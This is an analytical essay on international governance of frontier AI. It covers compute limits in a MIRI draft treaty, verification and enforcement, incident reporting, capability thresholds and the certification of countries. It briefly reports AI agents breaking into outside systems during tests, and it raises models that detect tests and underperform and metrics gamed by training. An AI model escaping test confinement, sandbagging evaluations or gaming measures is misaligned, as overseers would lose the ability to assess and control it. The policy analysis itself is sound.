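Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and Abeyta released a draft treaty in November 2025, and it appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Under their treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing AI.

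The main limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They measure computing power in "H100-equivalents", a unit named after a common Nvidia chip.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Over 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Over 10²³ operations | Banned |
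| Other training | Over 10²² operations | American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it |
| Other training | Up to 10²² operations | Unrestricted |
| Keeping a cluster of AI chips | Over 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025 | Only in a monitored facility |

These limits are strict. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, twenty times the proposed maximum. The limit on chips supports the limits on training. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach 10²² in a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. The limit on retraining older models is the weakest, because the same cluster could reach 10²³ in about ten weeks without coming under routine monitoring.

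Members would have 120 days to find their larger chip clusters and move them to declared sites. They would then update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories.

The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise defeat the limits on computing. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. The draft lets a technical body ban or monitor research on more efficient training, on training spread across many sites, and on better AI chips. To check compliance, the United States and China could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis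 would remain legal.

A member that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation within five days. The Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, can then order more monitoring, require the violator to give up chips or call for sanctions. Members should normally try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. If these fail, or in an emergency, a member may take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI facilities. The attacker must state its purpose publicly and stop once the threat ends. These provisions also apply to countries that never joined or have left.

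### What its authors concede

Scher and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks to their proposal. The world would lose useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Inspections could leak secrets. They also acknowledge that governments could abuse the new powers to track chips and researchers, but they think a company that controlled a superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom.

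They also identify several weak points. Algorithms can improve in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought roughly two years' worth of progress at once. A different approach to AI might need far fewer chips. The draft also leaves most existing chips in place, so a country that openly abandoned the agreement could quickly start a large training run. Destroying the chips would delay such a run for perhaps a decade, but at a much higher cost to everyone else.

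Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet want such an agreement. They propose starting with joint declarations, secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. The channel for AI incidents that the United States announced in September 2026 resembles one of these steps. MIRI's *Summary* places negotiations on binding limits in the stage after such channels. Delay makes the agreement harder to design. Scher and colleagues judged their limits sufficient for 2025, but by their estimate 10²⁴ operations now achieve about what 3 × 10²⁴ did then. If someone trains a dangerous model before the agreement starts, inspectors would also have to control who runs it, which would be much more intrusive.

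### Can anyone verify the limits?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many question whether the IAEA is a good model. They point out that AI is software, that it changes faster than institutions do, and that private companies lead its development. Governments also have no shared experience like Hiroshima to convince them of the danger, and the IAEA itself has struggled with enforcement.

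The most obvious difference between AI models and uranium is that once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and no inspector can recover every copy. Belfield replies that training a frontier model still requires enormous amounts of physical equipment, and that many of the parts and machines for making AI chips have only one to three suppliers. This is a good answer for future models, but it does little about those already in circulation, which Scher and colleagues accept that people will continue to use.

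Chips are also harder to find than nuclear material because they emit no radiation. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with around 10,000 H100-equivalents. A hidden site with 1,000 could pass the 10²⁴ limit in twelve days at full speed, but it would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶, the scale that Belfield associated with frontier models in 2024. A small secret site could therefore break the rules long before it produced anything dangerous, unless algorithms improved a lot.

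That condition makes the ban on research essential, but the ban is also the hardest part to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 AI researchers, few enough to keep track of. But they admit that a new approach might need only a few people with ordinary computers. Whistleblowers could expose some of this work, and the draft offers them asylum, but a government would still have a good chance of hiding a small team on a military base.

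Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told the Russian news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that verification is practically impossible, because advanced work may be secret and AI has so many users and applications. Secrecy is the stronger objection. The number of users matters less than he suggests if inspectors concentrate on training, because few organisations can afford to train AI at the largest scale.

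Inspections could also reveal secrets to competitors. Under the draft, a developer must let inspectors examine all the code and data for a monitored training run. Inspectors may not take data away, but the technical body must pass everything it learns to the United States and China. A French company would therefore expose its methods to two governments whose companies compete with it. Controls built into chips could reduce this problem by revealing only whether a run was legal.

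Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison is still useful despite such differences, because it gives researchers theories of deterrence and arms control, shows them past mistakes and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a convincing reason to study nuclear history, but a weaker reason to copy the IAEA. In one of the reviewed studies, Mauricio Baker is more hopeful about verification and thinks the problems may become manageable if inspectors focus on chips and governments develop the methods in advance.

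### Binding the strongest states and using force

The Baruch Plan of 1946 shows how hard it is to get a strong state to accept limits. The United States proposed that an international organisation take over all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as a way to preserve American dominance, according to a study by Boudreaux and colleagues included in Hatz's review. They argue that the NPT became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons.

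The draft agreement avoids part of this problem by giving the United States and China equal votes and applying the same limits to both. But Scher and colleagues still expect the United States to see the loss of its lead as a sacrifice. Other countries would have to accept limits that two foreign governments can change without them. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join once they understand the danger, and would use access to AI infrastructure or sanctions to persuade the rest. Belfield hopes that tests of new models will provide the evidence of danger that governments lack.

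The provisions on force raise a more immediate danger. Only members promise not to retaliate against a justified strike, so attacking the data centres of a nuclear-armed country outside the agreement could start a nuclear war. The evidence used to justify a strike may also be wrong, as it was when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, and a strike can leave inspectors knowing less than before, as happened in Iran.

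Scher and colleagues reply that states will attack serious threats whatever a treaty says, so clear rules may prevent misunderstandings and make a strike less likely. Clear rules help only if both sides agree on the facts, but the draft lets each state decide whether its own evidence is credible, and the council reviews the attack afterwards. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals might deter one another without a treaty, because each could sabotage the other's AI projects.

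### When the violator is the United States or China

The coalition would have no army and no control over trade, so its members would have to carry out any punishment. This could work very well against a small country, because the United States and China could cut off its chip supply and much of its trade, but it would work much less well against either of those two countries.

Suppose American intelligence discovers a secret Chinese data centre. The United States can ask for a challenge inspection, but the council, which includes China, must approve it by consensus. China can also block a finding that it broke the agreement and any call for sanctions. If the United States appealed to the UN Security Council, China would use its veto there. China would face the same obstacles if the United States cheated. Under the chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, an accused government cannot block an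 inspection alone.

The United States could still impose its own sanctions or attack the site, then veto any finding that it had acted improperly. The agreement would therefore have to be self-enforcing between the two strongest members. Each would comply only as long as it expected the other to notice cheating in time and respond despite the harm to itself. The coalition's inspectors could make detection more likely, but the strongest case for enforcement rests on the assumption that even an early warning may leave too little time to respond.

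Scher and colleagues mention ways to punish a strong member without a vote but leave them out of the draft. The two countries could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, or make chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. They could also place important data centres in third countries, which could seize them after a breach. A government that accepted any of these would let foreign governments shut down computers its economy relied on, perhaps during an unrelated dispute.

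## Designs for AI between advice and sanctions

A government that would never let foreigners switch off its computers might still agree to report accidents, explain publicly why it ignores a standard, or attend an emergency meeting. Five designs for AI build on such commitments. None gives an international body the power to punish, although under the last one member states would restrict trade.

| Design | Who sets the standard | Who checks | What follows a bad finding | Most likely failure |
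|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared incident reports | Governments and developers, who agree on definitions | Mainly the developers, with victims as a cross-check | Warnings and repairs | Developers keep incidents secret |
| Standards with public exemptions | A technical body, by majority vote | Other governments, or auditors if members allow them | The government must explain itself | The countries that matter most exempt themselves |
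| Inspection and publication | Member governments | The body's own experts | Regulators, buyers and insurers read the report and decide what to do | Developers refuse access, or nobody acts |
| Thresholds that trigger a meeting | Member governments, with scientific advice | Developers or outside evaluators | Governments must meet within days | They meet and decide nothing |
| Certification of countries | An international AI organisation | Its auditors | Members restrict AI trade | Members cannot afford to exclude a large country |

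### Shared incident reports

*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took about 17,600 actions over five days when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A company could count that as one incident or as thousands, or leave it out if it reported only lasting damage. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models reached real outside systems during similar tests. These figures don't show whose models are safer, because the companies may count incidents differently.

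A shared system would therefore start by defining an incident, grading its seriousness and setting a deadline for reporting it. The idea has unusually wide support. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also wanted governments to hear of serious incidents quickly. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, went further and suggested requiring companies to share the full record of what an agent did, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Such a record would help other potential victims most, but it could reveal unrepaired security flaws.

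The rules for reporting nuclear accidents offer a precedent. In April 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the explosion at Chernobyl until Swedish instruments detected the fallout two days later. Within five months governments had adopted a convention that obliges them to notify others promptly of accidents that could spread radiation across borders. The convention contains no penalties, but governments know that their neighbours' instruments will probably expose them if they stay silent. AI incidents produce no fallout, so a system for reporting them needs another way to discover what developers fail to report.

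Reports from victims could help estimate how many incidents go unreported. Suppose developers report 30 incidents in a year, victims report 20, and 10 appear on both lists. Developers have reported half of the incidents that victims reported. If they reported half of all incidents, the total is about 60. The two lists contain 40 different incidents, so about 20 are on neither. This estimate is too low if victims mostly notice the same spectacular cases that developers cannot conceal, and it misses incidents that stay inside a company.

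The system can also penalise honesty, because a company that reports ten incidents looks worse than one that reports none. American aviation addresses this with a confidential reporting system that NASA has run since 1976. Pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes can avoid some penalties. Confidential reports help engineers fix problems, but customers and regulators cannot react to incidents they never hear about. A reporting system for AI would probably need to send full details confidentially to the people who can repair the flaws and publish a short notice for everyone else.

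### Standards with public exemptions

ICAO's members must apply its standards or notify it that their own rules differ. An AI body could require the same of its members. For example, it might vote that developers must test new models for the ability to carry out cyberattacks before releasing them. Each government would have 60 days to put the standard into its own rules or publish its reasons for doing something else.

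The main benefit of the notice rule is that an unwilling government cannot block a standard for everyone else. The talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons have stalled for decades partly because they need consensus. Under the notice rule, a government that objected would exempt itself, and the standard would apply elsewhere. That government would also have to defend the exemption to its own parliament and press, which some governments would find harder than quietly doing nothing.

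Other countries would not mind opting out. Amendments to the World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks bind every member that does not object in time. In July 2025 the United States rejected amendments that members had adopted the year before, saying they threatened American sovereignty. The rejection was legal and had almost no consequences for the country. If the United States and China exempted themselves from an AI standard, it would cover only about 10 percent of the computing power that the UN panel counted in the largest AI supercomputers, even if every other country accepted it.

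Governments may also depart from a standard without telling anyone. A rule requiring them to report departures works much better with audits, through which ICAO learned a good deal about its members' actual practices.

### A body that inspects and publishes

In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", should be able to check how developers manage risks (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). An international body could employ such experts on behalf of many governments. They could check that a company ran the tests it promised, that it released the model it tested, and that somebody monitors the agents it uses internally. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also argue that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop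 and deploy frontier models.

After a bad finding, the body would publish a report and leave it to others to act. A hospital that buys an AI system has some reason to read the report, because the hospital may be liable if the system fails. An insurer or a government department choosing a supplier also has some reason to read it. These buyers could play the part that banks play for FATF, provided they can switch to another product.

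The body would need a firm right to publish. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned Burnham, said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Companies have good reasons to withhold some things, such as model weights and unfixed security flaws. But if a company can decide which criticisms to remove, readers will not know how much to trust what is left. The member governments could agree in advance on a short list of what companies may withhold. The body could then publish its verdict in every case, along with any refusal of access.

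Inspectors also make mistakes, which matter more when strangers will act on the findings. Suppose a developer has broken a rule in ten of every 100 inspections. Inspectors catch eight of the ten, but wrongly report a breach in nine of the other 90. If the body published all 17 accusations, more than half would be wrong. If a second team with the same error rates independently repeated those 17 inspections, it would confirm on average 6.4 of the true findings and 0.9 of the false ones. If the body published only the confirmed accusations, about 88 percent would be right, but it would miss more of the real breaches and take longer to report the rest.

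### Thresholds that trigger a meeting

In September 2026 the leaders of about twenty countries asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

Governments would first agree on a threshold, such as the ability to carry out AI research without human help. Once a developer or evaluator reported that a model had crossed it, the governments would have to meet within, say, a week, hear the evidence and state what each intended to do. They would not have to agree on anything. The rule would still be useful, because calling an emergency meeting is normally a political decision that a government can delay for fear of causing panic or offending an ally. It would also give rivals the same evidence at the same time, which is the kind of help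 two states need in the mild case of the racing game.

The start of the Covid-19 pandemic shows how such a rule can fail. The World Health Organization's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and could not agree on whether to declare an international emergency. The organisation declared one, its highest alarm at the time, on 30 January. An independent panel later called February a lost month, because most governments waited to see what would happen. Governments had not decided how they would respond to an alarm, though they had a procedure for raising one.

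An AI agreement could include a default response that applies unless governments decide otherwise. For instance, developers might have to postpone any larger training run until the meeting ended. Such a pause would be short, but governments would find it much harder to accept than a duty to talk, because it would restrict companies.

### What a threshold should measure

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text.

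A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, or part of a word. To calculate perplexity, evaluators take the probabilities the model gave to the *n* words that actually came next, multiply them together, take the *n*th root and divide 1 by the result. If a model gives the right word a probability of 1/4 every time, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely words. If it gives the right word a probability of 1/2 every time, its perplexity is 2, which is better because lower perplexity means better predictions.

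Perplexity has advantages as a measure. It is a single number that improves fairly smoothly as companies use more computing power and data, so engineers can often forecast it before training begins. A government could therefore learn that a planned model was likely to cross a threshold while there was still time to discuss it. Outside evaluators could calculate perplexity on a secret collection of texts if the company let them see the model's probabilities.

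Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan, who had led a well-known 2020 study of how predictably measures like perplexity improve, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. He also thought that companies could easily game it and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

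Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or running experiments without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company that had reached the limit could keep increasing its model's abilities while its perplexity stayed the same. It could even train the model to predict the test texts badly while keeping its other skills. Outperforming humans at prediction is also weak evidence of outperforming them at work. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models of that time predicted the next word better than people do, though those models could not have done most people's jobs.

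The alternatives have different faults. A limit on computing power becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve, which is why Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research. Tests of a model's abilities most directly measure the danger that governments worry about, but evaluators can run them only after training, and a model may detect a test and underperform. Combining these measures is probably the sensible course. Evaluators could use a forecast of computing power or perplexity to choose which models to examine, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities could then determine whether governments have to meet. Kaplan's criticism applies most strongly to using perplexity alone.

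OpenAI's proposal also concerns an agreement among companies. Governments could rely on it only if someone other than the companies measured the models, including those a company uses internally and never releases.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes the most ambitious of the five designs. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries rather than companies, a method taken from aviation, shipping and FATF. Member governments would agree on minimum standards for developers and data centres. The IAIO's auditors would check whether a country had put the standards into law and whether its regulator could enforce them, and might score the results as FATF does.

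If a country failed, members could ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from that country and stop exporting chips and models to it. The organisation would not impose these measures itself, and Trager and colleagues note that it would not need special powers under a treaty.

National regulators would inspect the companies, so an American or French developer would not have to open its computers to foreign officials. A country without the necessary experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies instead. These features make the plan easier for governments to accept than the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, which relies on foreign inspectors. But a regulator may be lenient with a company that its government considers a national champion. The plan also covers only civilian AI, so a government could move a dangerous project into its military.

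Members will be tempted to leave the trade bans to others, because each ban costs them business. Trager and colleagues suggest that after a certain date, a country would have to write the bans into its own law to be certified. A member that kept trading with an uncertified country would then risk its own certificate. Avoiding enforcement would require governments to act together, as enforcement itself usually does. The plan's weakness is that it depends on the organisation being willing to withdraw a certificate from, say, Germany because German companies were still buying from an uncertified supplier.

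#### How much trade members must control

Suppose a country gains 20 from having lax rules, and its AI-related trade is worth 100. Auditors discover the breach with probability 0.8, and members then cut off the share *s* of that trade they control. The country expects to lose 0.8 × 100 × *s*, or 80*s*. The threat of losing this trade deters it only if 80*s* is greater than 20, so members must control more than 25 percent of the trade.

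The answer changes quickly with the assumptions.

| Gain from lax rules | Chance of discovery | Share of trade that members must control |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 | More than 25% |
| 20 | 0.5 | More than 40% |
| 20 | 0.2 | No share is enough |
| 40 | 0.8 | More than 50% |
| 90 | 0.8 | No share is enough |

The calculation assumes that members will always carry out the threat. If the country sees only an even chance of that, the share in the first row doubles to more than 50 percent. The same happens if the country can replace half of the lost trade by selling to non-members at the old price. But a country that loses the gain from its lax rules as soon as auditors discover them expects to gain only 4, so a coalition with slightly more than 5 percent of its trade would be enough. That might apply to cheap, carelessly run data centres, but not to a dangerous model that someone has already trained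 and copied.

#### What customs officers can see

Members must also be able to recognise the goods they are supposed to exclude. Inspectors can check an aircraft's papers on the runway, but a car's software doesn't show whether an engineer wrote part of it with a model from an uncertified country. Trager and colleagues accept that trade controls designed for physical goods would have to develop further to deal with software. Freely downloadable models are even harder to exclude, because an import ban has little effect when there is no seller and anyone may already have a copy.

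Trade law may leave room for a ban on uncertified AI. In 1989 the US Congress banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. The WTO's appeal judges ruled in 1998 that the United States had applied the ban unfairly. The United States then gave countries more freedom to choose how they protected turtles, and the judges accepted the revised scheme in 2001. A ban on uncertified AI would have a better chance of surviving a challenge if it treated all countries alike and accepted different laws that worked equally well.

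### Who could exclude the United States or China

*Trusted AI Partnerships* (2026), from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, says the United States and China dominate frontier models, computing power and applications. Exclusion would be a serious threat for most other countries. A Gulf state that wants to host large data centres has to import nearly all of the chips. A refusal by the United States alone to sell them would probably exceed the 25 percent in the example.

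Other countries have some leverage over the United States. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC manufactures most of those chips in Taiwan, and South Korean companies supply most of the special memory that AI chips need. If their governments acted together, they could slow American AI development considerably. But ASML's machines contain essential American parts, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection, so it is hard to imagine these governments taking part.

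Customers are another possible source of pressure. Alphabet earned about 29 percent of its 2024 revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, though most of that came from advertising rather than AI. A European coalition might therefore control more than a quarter of the trade of some large American companies. That share would be enough to deter the United States if it gained only 20 from lax rules. An administration that sees AI as the basis of national power would put the gain much higher, and if it put the gain at 90, no loss of trade would deter it. European businesses and public services also run on American cloud computing, so losing access to it would hurt them immediately.

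The United States has already shown that it can cut off other countries' access to AI models. After the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable two of its models in June 2026, members of the Dutch parliament asked whether Europeans had lost access solely because of an American decision that they had no say in and could not appeal. The Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, Aerdts (2026), answered yes, adding that all users had lost access. No European government could have disabled an American model worldwide in the same way.

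China would be difficult to exclude for a different reason. The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022, so part of the penalty is already in place, and China has responded by making more of its own chips. A threat of further trade restrictions therefore has less force, much as FATF's blacklist adds little to the penalties Iran already faces. Offering to lift existing restrictions in return for certified rules might achieve more, if China believed the United States would keep its word. China can also retaliate. It refines most of the world's rare earth metals, which the electronics industry needs, and it limited exports of them in 2025.

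Certification could therefore put pressure on almost any country except the United States and China, the two that matter most. If both joined, they could bring in nearly every other country, but each would have to join because it wanted what the agreement offered. If only one joined, the other could supply the countries that the members excluded.

### Where governments stand

Besides proposing mandatory testing and a possible new institution, the leaders who signed the September call asked companies to have their models independently evaluated, and governments to set common standards and share reports of serious incidents. The signatories included the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore, and the president of the European Commission. The list had grown to 21 countries by 22 September, when the Dutch government published it, but the United States, China, Britain,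 France, Japan and India were missing, Stanciuc reported. The leaders asked UN members only to "explore" a new institution, so even the signatories have not promised to create one.

France chaired the Security Council meeting the next day, the first to focus specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned against a drift towards global governance, and the Center on International Cooperation reports that China took the opposite position. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes the two governments as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails or should be left mostly to markets.

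The companies asked for more international cooperation than the American government was offering. Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and called for common standards for measuring what models can do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted a system for states to assess frontier models and verify one another's promises. Bengio asked for licensing of frontier AI and rejected the claim that companies are trapped in a race. He told the Council that the companies had said they would slow down if they could, and that they can.

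In November, three of the missing governments, Britain, France and Japan, joined six other countries and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, in signing a more specific declaration in Paris. According to the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. Developers committed to having a way to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. On incidents, the signatories only recognised the value of common classifications and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. The United States and China did not sign, and Google and Meta are not on the list of companies.

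Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI that month in Shenzhen. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and China said in its account that AI should remain under human control. Neither government announced details. Agreement this general is compatible with adopting any of the five designs or none of them.

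#### Britain's plans for the G20

The G20 brings together most of the world's largest economies, including the United States and China, and Britain takes over its presidency in 2027. In September, Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November, he announced that he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

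The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and be kept from people who would misuse it. The second aim corresponds to shared incident reports and the third to inspection, but the announcement includes no penalties.

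Burnham was responding partly to a letter from the British AI Security Institute. In it, the institute warned that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it called this highly uncertain. The institute was due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 leaders met in Miami in December. Britain has also offered the institute's help to other countries, and on 12 November signed a statement with Norway on making their approaches to AI governance compatible. The statement creates no legal obligations, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

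The G20 is a difficult place to seek such a deal. Under the American presidency, its members agreed in September on principles for emerging technologies that favour innovation and investment, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). Earlier that week, a White House official said the United States would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (2026). Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, lists obstacles including American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a tight timetable.

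Britain's best chance is probably to work through the existing network of government institutes, which already includes the United States, rather than propose a new institution. The network could write common test methods and incident definitions. An agreement on these would do little to restrain anyone in 2027, but governments could later build on it through their own laws.

### How national law can make a standard binding

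Companies may have to obey an international standard even if the body that wrote it has no authority over them. The International Accounting Standards Board, a private organisation, writes accounting rules and cannot fine anyone. Since 2005 the European Union has required companies listed on its stock exchanges to use those rules in their group accounts, and national regulators can penalise those that do not. The Union must endorse each standard before it becomes binding, and in 2004 it left out parts of one that European banks disliked.

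Aviation law works in a similar way. Trager and colleagues quote a Chinese law that makes meeting ICAO's minimum standards a condition for recognising foreign licences and airworthiness certificates, and the European Union has a comparable rule. ICAO did not need power over China for its standards to have this effect.

A parliament could do the same for AI by requiring an independent evaluator to test every frontier model with the international method before a company sells it. The national regulator would impose the fines, and a company that objected could go to the national courts. The European Union already has most of what it needs, because the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the AI Act. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how their safety frameworks take international standards into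 account, so those standards can affect American companies while the federal government opposes global governance.

Legislators would have to decide what happens when the standard changes. If the law names one edition, it may be out of date within a year. If it automatically adopts every new edition, foreign experts will in effect change national law, which some constitutions do not allow. As a compromise, each update could take effect after 90 days unless the government or parliament objects. This would combine national law with the public-exemption design and leave elected politicians in control.

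Market access gives regulators leverage over companies only when they want to sell something. Burnham worried most that AI could soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and a company could use such a system internally for months before offering it to a customer in Europe. Only the country where the developer works can easily regulate what happens before a sale, so the laws needed for most of the leading models would have to be American or Chinese.

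### Objections from both sides

Critics who want stricter rules fear that a weak international body would give governments an excuse to do nothing themselves. Britain is open to this criticism. It will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, although members of parliament want stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the talks produce only principles, Britain could still have no treaty or dedicated AI law at the end of 2027.

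A British law would have limited influence over companies that develop AI models in California, but the history of the ozone treaty suggests that the government need not wait for an international agreement. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, nine years before governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The ban gave American companies experience with substitutes and a reason to want foreign competitors to face the same rules. A British law on testing and incident reports could give other governments something to copy, and Britain could amend it if the G20 agreed on a different standard.

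The American objection is that a body with a modest role may later be given a larger one. There is some evidence for this. FATF's members created it to fight the laundering of drug money, then extended its work to terrorist financing in 2001 and to the financing of weapons proliferation in 2012. The OPCW's members also extended its mandate in 2018, to let it name the users of chemical weapons. An organisation that began by collecting incident reports could similarly end up certifying countries, and American companies might then need its approval to sell abroad.

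Governments can reduce that risk in the founding agreement by giving the body an expiry date, requiring unanimity for any new task, or letting members exempt themselves from new standards. Trager and colleagues also describe ways to give the leading AI countries more influence, such as permanent seats or weighted votes. The IAEA, for example, reserves seats on its Board for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. But a veto over new tasks would also let the United States or China keep the body weak after the danger had grown.

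The United States would still face foreign rules if it stayed out of an international AI body. Governments of other large markets could follow the European Union in regulating the models that companies offer there, without the body's approval. American officials would have more influence over those laws if they helped write the standards on which they are based.
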